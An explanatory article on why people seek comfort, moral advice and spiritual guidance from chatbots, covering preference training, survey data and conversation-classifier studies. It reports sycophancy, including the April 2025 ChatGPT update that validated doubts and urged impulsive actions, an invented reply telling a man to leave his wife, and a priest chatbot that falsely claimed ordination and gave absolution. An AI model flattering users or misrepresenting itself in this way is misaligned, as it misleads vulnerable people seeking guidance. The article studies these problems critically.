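# Turning to chatbots for consolation and reflection, and when reliance becomes misplaced trust

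## What people seek from chatbots, and how the systems produce it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow others. Companies market chatbots mainly as aids to writing, programming and research, but people also use them to talk about grief, guilt, loneliness and doubts about God. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus and had seen less of this use a year earlier.

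Such requests differ a good deal, as three invented exchanges may show.

A widow writes to a chatbot at three in the morning that she has put out two cups again, one for her late husband. The chatbot replies that many people keep such habits for months, and asks how he took his tea. She types for twenty minutes and goes back to bed.

A churchgoer tells a chatbot that she stayed away while her father was dying, and asks whether she is forgiven. The chatbot explains what her church teaches about repentance, then asks what she would say to her father now.

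A man describes four years of quarrels to a chatbot and asks whether he should leave his wife. The chatbot answers that he has given enough and deserves to be happy.

The widow wants consolation, which is relief from a feeling. The reply asserts so little that hardly any of it could be false. The churchgoer may want consolation too, but the reply she gets invites reflection by giving her material and a question and leaving the thinking to her. The man wants guidance, a verdict he can act on, and warmth is a poor measure of its quality. The reply treats his account of four years as complete, though his wife has had no say in it.

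People move between these kinds of request within a single conversation. The widow may ask whether she should have called the ambulance sooner, and a soothing reply would also be a medical claim. The software uses the same mechanism to answer all of these requests.

### How a comforting reply comes about

Developers first train a model to make predictions about billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever it predicts badly. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Condolence letters, advice columns, sermons and support forums all influence those probabilities, so a message about a dead husband makes the phrases that people write to the bereaved more likely. But at this stage the model only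 continues text, and it might as easily add another paragraph in the widow's voice or a callous reply like those on a bad forum. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that predicting the next word and giving people accurate, helpful answers are aims that only partly overlap.

Developers narrow that gap with further training. OpenAI describes two stages. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies, receives scores for them, and changes so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores combine several signals, among them whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Some signals come from people who compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called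 a reward model or preference model, learns to predict these choices and can then score millions of replies without a person reading them.

The company can then instruct the model on what manner to adopt through a system prompt, a text inserted before the user's first message. On a companion app, this prompt may give the model a name, a life story and a fondness for the user. Users normally never see it. Changing the prompt can alter the model's behaviour quickly. When an update to ChatGPT went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to soften the model's behaviour, a day before it began to withdraw the update.

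The software also provides memory by saving notes or passages from earlier conversations and adding them to the text the model reads before it answers. If the notes include the husband's name and the tea he liked, the reply can mention both. To the widow, this may feel like an old friend remembering, and in a practical sense the system has kept something of hers, though the model itself usually hasn't changed since she last wrote.

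None of these steps requires anyone to find out whether the widow is better off a month later. A company could measure that and train on it, but in the spring of 2025 OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### Why preference training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers have suspected for several years that human ratings encourage it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and had a language model label each pair on 23 features. They then calculated which features predicted the reply people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors,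 as was truthfulness, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

How could so slight a lean matter? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability is proportional to

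old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Take invented numbers for the man with the unhappy marriage. Before this training the model sides with him in 40 percent of its replies and questions his account in the other 60. Raters who see one reply of each sort choose the agreeing one three times in five. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, agreement then earns a reward higher by the logarithm of 1.5, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. With β at 1, the model sides with him half the time. With β at 4, it does so in 77 percent of its replies, although the raters never leaned further than three to two.

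Agreeing replies vary in quality, and so do corrective ones. Shapira and colleagues show that raters can therefore favour agreement in most comparisons without making the model more agreeable, if a few corrective replies score far higher. They also show that the effect is small where the model already gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes. A question about a marriage, to which many replies are plausible, should then be more exposed than a question about the date of a battle, though this is an inference, since their own tests used factual questions. Each question came with a hint or challenge from the user that pointed the wrong way. They collected 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Selecting the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches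 made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters favor replies that agree with the user. A rater may prefer the reply that feels kinder or saves face, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief. The second possibility leads them to conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. A man who gives a thumbs-up to advice about his own marriage is one example.

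The newest evidence suggests that people's preference for agreeable replies is smaller and less consistent than usually claimed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement, because a user who is right should be told so. Across three large sets of human ratings, ties were the most common result. The winning reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The cases closest to the unhappy husband's are moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid. For these, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models, 3.4 points in a set rated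 by paid crowdworkers, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries to study differences in values. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages, but it cannot confirm it, because the sets also differ in content and in the instructions given to raters.

Developers also use language models instead of people to judge responses against written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. They chose those values because they expected them to cause problems, so the result shows that criteria can have this effect, but not that they typically do.

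Memory had a larger effect in their tests. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation also tended to raise agreement, even when it came from a different persona, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. The personas were synthetic and the researchers wrote the questions to tempt the models into agreeing, so the seven-point rise shows how susceptible the models are more than it predicts their behavior in ordinary use. The finding is still relevant to the husband, whose chatbot may have notes on every quarrel he has reported but nothing from his wife.

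The April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows several of these pressures at work in a product. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company withdrew it within days. Its early diagnosis was that the changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The episode shows that a company can unintentionally release a markedly more flattering model, though it does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

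### Four types of chatbot

Developers vary these ingredients by product. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, isn't designed specifically for companionship or therapy, but it will discuss personal matters such as a husband's death. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers a continuing social or emotional relationship, often with a character who plays a friend or lover. Bengio and colleagues report that some companion apps have tens of millions of users. Therapy chatbots are meant to help with mental health problems such as low mood or anxiety, often through exercises from an established treatment.

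Religious chatbots answer from the texts of a tradition or take on a religious role, and the choice of role can change what a reply means. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin. It told users it had been ordained in Rome, heard confessions and pronounced absolution. Within two days the organisation had recast it as a layman. A churchgoer who asked whether she was forgiven would have received an imitation of a sacrament from the priest version and an explanation from the lay version.

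A chatbot's type describes what its maker intended, but users may have other purposes. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people drifted into relationships with chatbots they had been using for work. Findings about one type also generalize poorly to others. The benefits of a therapy chatbot with set exercises and the harms of a companion app that plays a jealous lover are both weak evidence of how late-night talks with a general-purpose chatbot affect people.

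### ELIZA and the secretary

People confided in chatbots long before today's systems existed. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It scanned a typed sentence for keywords, matched the sentence against a template and rearranged the pieces into a reply. For example, "I am very unhappy these days" fits the pattern "I am" plus anything, so the program replied "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" When it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

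Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. He chose the role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that making this assumption helps the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood".

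Users told ELIZA about troubles in their lives and relationships, and according to IEEE Spectrum they still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. In the most famous case, his secretary, who had watched him build the program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. The story rests on Weizenbaum's own account. Berry and Ciston (2024), who have searched the archives for her, point out that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the published dialogue. They also note that the dialogue exists in several versions and was tidier in print than in the records. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) add that ELIZA was a more sophisticated platform than its reputation as a simple imitation therapist suggests.

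In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to David Berry's essay *The Limits of Computation*, he accepted that computers could make psychiatric judgements, perhaps even correct ones, but held that people ought not to give them the task, because the machine would reach its answer on grounds that no human being should accept. As early as 1972 he had complained that with such systems "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". Many psychiatrists around him disagreed and, as Berry and Ciston recount, urged him to develop the program for clinical use.

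Weizenbaum's observations do not fully support the conclusions he drew from them. They show that people will confide in a program and want privacy while they do it. His secretary knew that she was typing to a machine, and a person may want to be alone with a diary without having any delusions about it. Weizenbaum also did not measure whether the conversations left anyone better or worse off. His objection about responsibility does not depend on such measurements, and it is stronger now because a current chatbot will give direct advice, such as telling a man to leave his wife, while Weizenbaum's therapist script mostly turned a speaker's words back into questions.

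### Reliance, deference and trust

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or for help in managing feelings. It is not in itself harmful, and the widow with her two cups may be doing nothing more worrying than someone who puts the radio on. Reliance becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's judgement. The widow would be overreliant if she could no longer get through a night without the chatbot, or had stopped answering her sister's calls because the chatbot was easier. Terms vary in the literature, and the "emotional dependence" that Bengio and colleagues discuss is a stricter category that involves intense craving, submission and self-deception.

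Relational harm is an adverse outcome that arises in or through a person's relationship with a chatbot. It is distinct from how the person relies on the chatbot. For example, a user who otherwise leads a full life may grieve when a company changes a companion's character overnight.

Deference means accepting a chatbot's verdict on a personal or moral question in place of one's own judgement. It doesn't require emotional attachment. Someone could consult a chatbot once, feel nothing for it, and still follow its advice. Attachment can also exist without deference. For example, a widow could talk to a chatbot every night for a year and never take its word on anything.

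Many philosophers define trust as relying on someone while also regarding them as answerable if they let you down. A traveller may rely on an alarm clock to wake her, but she trusts a friend who has promised to do it. If both fail, only the friend owes her an apology. People disagree about whether a chatbot is more like the clock or the friend, and about when reliance becomes overreliance.

Surveys can show how many people say they turn to chatbots, for what, and how they think it went. Conversation records can show what users and chatbots wrote to each other, though seldom what the user did next. A randomised experiment can show that a chatbot caused a change in the people who took part, over the weeks researchers followed them. Personal accounts and clinical reports can show that an experience occurs and how it unfolded for someone, but not how common it is or what would have happened without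 the chatbot. Lawsuits can make a company's internal documents and a user's full conversations public, and a judgment can settle who is legally liable, but a complaint alone shows only what one side alleges.

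## Surveys of who turns to chatbots for comfort, moral advice and spiritual guidance

About one American adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent use one for companionship, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and showed a list of purposes only to the 49 percent who said yes. Among these users, 20 percent use a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 8 percent for companionship. Practical uses are more common. Among all adults, 42 percent search for information with a chatbot and 20 percent get medical advice from one.

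"Emotional support or advice" includes both the widow who wants consolation and the man who wants a verdict on whether to leave his wife. The 10 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many people let a chatbot settle a personal question for them. The companionship figure includes people who find company in ChatGPT as well as users of companion chatbots, because Pew asked about the purpose and not the product.

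Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that adults under 30 are about twice as likely as adults overall to get emotional support from chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 have sought emotional support or advice from chatbots and 16 percent have used them for casual conversation. Since 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots at all, roughly one in five teenage users has sought emotional support or advice, close to the figure for adult users.

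Black teenagers were more likely to have sought emotional support from a chatbot (21 percent) than Hispanic (13 percent) or white teenagers (8 percent). Only 18 percent of parents would be comfortable with their own child doing this and 58 percent would not, although the comfortable share was 30 percent in households that earn less than $30,000 a year. Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents, so some may have kept quiet about a habit their parents would object to.

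McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had turned to generative AI for "advice or help" when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1 percent had. The rate was 22.2 percent among those aged 18 to 21, but only 147 people of that age took part. Of all respondents who had sought such advice, about two thirds did so at least monthly.

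Higher figures usually come from a looser definition or a narrower group of people. In Israel, Dorit Hadar-Shoval of Tel-Hai University and colleagues found that 29.3 percent of respondents had turned to generative AI for emotional support or advice on coping (*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, 2026). The survey covered only people who had used a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini in the past year, and a single request was enough to count, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026). The fair American comparison is therefore Pew's 20 percent of chatbot users, though it is imperfect because "do you ever use" sounds more like a question about habits.

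A 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post found that a larger share of Americans, 27 percent according to Newsday, bring personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. That category includes entertainment and romantic chats as well as relationship advice and connection when alone. *Beyond Frequency* (2026) reports that 19.3 percent of Chinese university students use generative AI for chat or emotional companionship, a category that also combines idle conversation with something closer to friendship.

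| Survey | When and whom | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026; 5,119 US adults | Ever uses chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults, 20% of chatbot users |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Same survey | Ever uses chatbots "for companionship" | 4% of adults, 8% of chatbot users |
| McClain and colleagues | September–October 2025; 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Has ever used chatbots "to get emotional support or advice" | 12% of teenagers |
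| McBain and colleagues | February–March 2025; 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Has sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% of the age group |
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | November 2025; 584 Israeli users of generative AI aged 18–70 | Has at least once sought emotional support, coping advice or mental health help | 29.3% of users |
| *Beyond Frequency* | Published 2026; Chinese university students | Uses generative AI for chat or emotional companionship | 19.3% of students |

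The American estimates from Pew and from McBain and colleagues are probably the most dependable, because both drew on panels recruited at random. But few of the people approached for such panels end up answering. The response rate for Pew's adult survey was 3 percent, counting refusals at every stage. Pollsters can adjust for having too few young or less educated respondents much more easily than for having too few lonely ones.

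### Whether people think it helps

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 92.7 percent of the young people who had sought such advice called it somewhat or very helpful. Black respondents were much less likely than white respondents to say so, but the survey included only 103 Black respondents, and most of the young people surveyed had never sought such advice.

The wider public is more doubtful. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults. In the survey, 39 percent said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19 percent said they do more to help. For depression, the figures were 36 and 17 percent. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of them think chatbots hurt people who use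 them for loneliness.

These answers can all be sincere. Users who call a reply helpful are rating their own experience, often soon after it, while members of the public are judging what happens to other people. Neither group can observe how the users would have felt without the chatbot. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 74 percent of chatbot users said chatbots neither help nor hurt their own happiness, 16 percent said they help and 9 percent said they hurt. Most of those users don't go to chatbots for comfort, though, so the results are weak evidence about those who do.

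### Moral advice and religious people

Pew's list of nine purposes includes neither moral advice nor spiritual guidance. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) examines which people more often seek moral advice from chatbots, but doesn't estimate how many people do. The researchers expected religious people to be more open to asking a chatbot, contrary to the common assumption that faith would make people wary of it.

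The researchers ran two surveys on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 in September. They preregistered both, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand. The main question was "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with seven possible answers from "never" to "once a day or more". Respondents used the same scale to report how often they pray and attend services, and the average of those two answers was their score for religious behaviour.

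People who scored higher on religious behaviour asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Religious behaviour therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. The link held when the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. The correlations were somewhat weaker, at 0.21 and 0.27, when the researchers used people's own descriptions of how religious they are.

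Zheng and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to look for an explanation. The idea is to split a link between two things into a part that runs through some third thing, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Their main mediator was how often a person seeks moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them religious and none of them AI. In the first survey the calculation went like this:

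- Each extra point of religious behaviour went with 0.256 of a point more advice-seeking from the other sources.
- Among people with equal scores on religious behaviour and the other mediators, each extra point of that advice-seeking went with 0.882 of a point more advice-seeking from chatbots.
- The product, 0.256 × 0.882 ≈ 0.226, is the indirect effect.

The total link was about 0.316, so general advice-seeking accounted for some 70 percent of it, compared with about 45 percent in the second survey. A belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a smaller part. Open-mindedness on moral issues explained nothing more once the other mediators were included. Neither did deference to authority or a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike, both of which the researchers measured only in the second survey.

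So religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice largely because they ask all kinds of advisers for it. Consistent with this, religious behaviour in the second survey was a stronger predictor of asking chatbots among people with good access to other advisers, which suggests that the chatbot is more an additional adviser than a replacement. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers measured self-described religiosity instead of religious behaviour, or interest in advice instead of how often people asked for it.

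Zheng and colleagues conclude that religious people may be receptive "not despite their religiosity, but because of it", yet they also state that their data rule out causal inference. Respondents answered everything in one sitting, and the analysis could produce the same results if some people simply like to consult others and therefore turn to both church and chatbots. Belief in chatbots' authority could easily be a result of using them rather than a cause, since someone who has had a few good answers may come to regard the chatbot as an authority. The three main measures also share a scale from "never" to "once a day or more", so a person who tends to pick high numbers will score high on all of them. Mediation analysis can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right, because the researcher decides in advance which variable counts as cause and which as effect.

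The evidence for the authority explanation also looks weak. In the second survey, religious behaviour no longer clearly predicted belief in chatbots' authority once the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. The finding about general advice-seeking held after the same adjustment in both surveys.

The finding mostly concerns Christians and non-believers. Christians made up 57 or 58 percent of each sample, while the two surveys together included eight Muslims, eight Jews, seven Hindus and six Buddhists. These numbers are too small to show whether observant Muslims or Hindus behave in the same way. Zheng and colleagues also don't claim that people follow the moral advice they ask for, so their results concern seeking advice rather than deferring to it.

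### Spiritual guidance

The best-known figures on spiritual guidance measure attitudes. Barna, a company that surveys American Christians, questioned 1,514 US adults online in November 2025. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30 percent of adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among practising Christians, 34 percent agreed and 60 percent disagreed. Agreement was higher among younger adults, at 39 percent in Generation Z and 44 percent among millennials.

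Among practising Christians, 48 percent would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, compared with 12 percent of pastors. More practising Christians would trust it on other matters, including financial stability (61 percent), contentment (56 percent) and a sense of meaning or purpose (54 percent, compared with 6 percent of pastors).

The same people worry a great deal:

| Concern about AI | Practising Christians | Pastors |
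|---|---|---|
| It will misinterpret scripture | 83% | 94% |
| It will replace pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |
| It will begin to act as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |

Seventy-three percent of practising Christians also worry that people will lose their faith because of AI. Practising Christians are more concerned than pastors that AI will replace pastors.

Barna's head of research calls the combination of trust and fear "genuinely confounding". If 83 percent worry about scripture, only 17 percent do not, so at least half of the 34 percent who rate AI's advice as highly as a pastor's must share the worry. Still, the two views are compatible. The churchgoer from the first section might trust herself to notice a bad reading of the Gospel but doubt that her nephew would. She might also think that pastors sometimes misread scripture.

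That possibility makes answers to the question about pastors hard to interpret, because someone who has little trust in either pastors or AI can still agree that AI is "just as trustworthy." This matters most for the 30 percent figure for all adults, many of whom have no pastor. The figure also doesn't measure how many people have ever asked a chatbot for spiritual advice. Because it comes from a single survey, it can't support the claim in Barna's title that AI is "becoming" an authority.

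Barna produced the article in partnership with Gloo, a faith-technology company with a commercial interest in how Christians take to AI. The partnership is a reason to read the survey questions more closely than the headline, but it doesn't discredit the numbers, and Barna gives worries about AI as much space as trust in it.

### Distress, and which way the link runs

People in distress turn to chatbots more often than others do. In the Israeli survey, 47 percent of users in severe distress had sought emotional support or coping advice, compared with 29.3 percent of all users. The most widely reported study on the subject, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), measured how often people used AI rather than whether they sought support from it. It surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025, using online panels that people choose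 to join. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27.

After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI once a day had depression scores about one point higher than people who never used it. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than those who never did, so the heaviest users did not appear worse off than once-a-day users, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. Among people who used AI at least daily, 32 percent had at least moderate depression (a score of 10 or more), compared with 26 percent of everyone else. After adjustment, their odds of it were 1.29 times as high. The odds were 1.54 times as high among people aged 45 to 64, but the researchers found no clear link among those aged 18 to 24 or over 65.

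Perlis and colleagues also asked whether people used AI for work, school or personal purposes. Only personal use was associated with higher scores, by about 0.3 of a point. MediaOne's *Study Raises Concerns Over Using AI Chatbots For Emotional Support* (2026) and similar reports presented this as a finding about people who rely on chatbots emotionally. But the survey had no separate option for emotional support, and "personal use" includes planning holidays and finding recipes. One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the same problem and wanted to know whether people had used AI for emotional advice, for information or to improve their writing.

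Even if the link does reflect emotional use, it could arise without chatbots making anyone feel worse. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 chatbot users, 200 are in distress. Half of them seek comfort from a chatbot, as do a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 people who seek comfort, 100 (33 percent) are in distress, compared with 100 (14 percent) of the 700 who don't. A survey of this group would find distress more than twice as common among those who seek comfort, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

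If the chatbot relieves the distress of 25 of those 100 people, 75 of the 300 comfort-seekers are still distressed. That is 25 percent, compared with 14 percent of the rest. The survey would still find a link between chatbots and distress, even though in this example chatbots only helped. Similarly, a survey would find more illness among hospital patients than among other people, because sick people go to hospitals.

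A third event can also cause both sadness and chatbot use. A widow, for example, may be sad because her husband has died and write to a chatbot for the same reason. Perlis and colleagues consider their data equally consistent with AI use deepening depression, depression leading to more AI use, and neither causing the other.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues studied who turns to AI for support. People with attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear rejection, had used it more often, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers took distress into account. People with attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness and with depending on others, had used it less, even at the same level of distress. This sample therefore does not support the idea that chatbots are a refuge for people who shun human closeness. Distress was the main predictor, although a survey at a single moment cannot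 show whether it came before the AI use.

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict a later worsening of mental health. This pattern would be expected if distressed people seek out chatbots. However, this is a single study from one country, and dependence on AI is different from turning to it for comfort, so it can't show whether the same is true of grieving adults in the United States.

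Surveys that separate uses by purpose point in a similar direction. The same review cites a study of young adults in which use for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, and use for learning and exploration with less. *Beyond Frequency* found that Chinese students' depressive symptoms were linked to what they used generative AI for, but not to how often they used it. Chat and companionship had a weak link with more symptoms (a coefficient of 0.039), and the links for writing help (0.060) and programming (0.057) were slightly stronger. Students who are already struggling may have more overdue work to get help with, so the stronger links probably don't mean that programming with a chatbot is worse for mood than confiding in one.

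## Conversation records from deployed chatbots

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but chatbot companies have records of the actual conversations. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published analyses of millions of them. Both found that people mostly use general-purpose chatbots for practical tasks and that emotional conversations are a small share of the total. The size of that share depends on what each company counts as an emotional conversation, and the companies use software to classify them.

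### How software sorts the conversations

Companies analyze chatbot conversations by giving each one to a language model along with a question about it. Three million conversations are too many for people to read, and few users would want a company's staff to read theirs. Researchers call the combination of model and question a classifier. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 such questions for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One is "Is the user actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant?" Another is whether ChatGPT uses a pet name such as "honey". The possible answers are yes, no and unsure.

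Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. The other twenty run only if a related broad classifier returns a yes. This filters out irrelevant conversations, such as one about a spreadsheet, but also a lonely person's conversation if the broad classifiers miss the loneliness.

Anthropic uses Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built to find patterns in millions of conversations without anyone reading them. A model describes each conversation, and the software groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group. Researchers read the summaries, which contain phrases similar to what users wrote but not their exact words.

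Anthropic checked this kind of sorting by having three people label 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude's label for the type of conversation matched the human label 84 percent of the time, according to the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). That is respectable, since the human raters also found the types hard to separate. One conversation about a bad week at work can include advice about a colleague, career coaching and signs of burnout.

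In a separate check, Claude picked out conversations that seemed emotionally important to the user, and 14 percent of these fit none of the study's emotional categories. Many were requests for medical information or for help interpreting a dream or a poem, which Anthropic had deliberately left out. The study could therefore easily miss a widow asking whether she should have called the ambulance sooner.

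Classifiers can also misjudge a person's state while following their instructions correctly. When Anthropic measured whether users' messages became more positive during a conversation, it told the model to rate only the feeling expressed and ignore the subject. The instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message, though a therapist might hear it as a warning sign.

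Other signs of risk appear only gradually. In describing its work on self-harm and violence, OpenAI notes that they can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

Long conversations create the opposite problem, since every added message is another chance for a false flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in a hundred, and a single flag makes the whole conversation count as emotional. An unemotional conversation then has about a 10 percent chance of being miscounted if it has ten messages, and about a 63 percent chance if it has a hundred. Phang and colleagues faced this problem in a 28-day trial of 981 people, which they ran alongside their analysis of ordinary use. After they corrected for length, the heaviest users still stood out, but by less. For the ordinary ChatGPT conversations, they applied each question to the whole conversation, which avoids this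 build-up of errors.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before this project, according to The New York Times. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. They compared a random sample of voice users with a group of "power users". Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on a given day joined the power users, and the researchers then followed them for the rest of the study. In all, they classified more than three million conversations.

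Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, or never. Regular emotional use appeared mainly in the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

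Emotional use was therefore concentrated in a small minority even among the heaviest voice users. This doesn't show how large that minority is among all ChatGPT users, because voice users were already an unusual group. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as typed ones.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that predates ChatGPT. Companionship was the main motive for only 9.2 percent of users, but they had the most sessions and exchanges on average. Averages over all users can hide such a group, and counting conversations instead of users gives it extra weight.

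Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey, and could match about 400 of them to power users' classifier results. People who called ChatGPT a friend sought support from it and expressed affection for it more often than others did. So, at least among those who answered, the classifiers were detecting something that users themselves recognised. But the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people the researchers most wanted to reach.

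The researchers also followed changes over time for power users who were active on at least 14 days. Emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less frequent, but they increased for a minority. Since people joined the group on an unusually busy day, some decline afterwards is unsurprising. The increases are harder to interpret because Phang and colleagues had no information about events in users' lives. A widow who begins to talk about her husband in the third week would show the same increase as someone the chatbot was making dependent.

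### Estimating how many people are too attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to emotional overreliance as defined earlier and much narrower than turning to a chatbot for comfort, so the estimate is compatible with Pew's finding that a fifth of American chatbot users get emotional support or advice from one.

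By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October 2025 rate still applied, that rate would mean about 1.35 million people. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed, and that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for rare events.

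An invented classifier shows why. Suppose that 0.15 percent of a million users really are too attached, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too attached | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not too attached | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 users the classifier flags, 1,350 (12 percent) are too attached. It wrongly flags only 1 percent of unattached users, but there are so many of them that these false flags far outnumber the attached users. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 740 unattached users.

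The same problem affects estimates of the total. A company that simply reported the share of users flagged would say 1.13 percent, more than seven times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier errs:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

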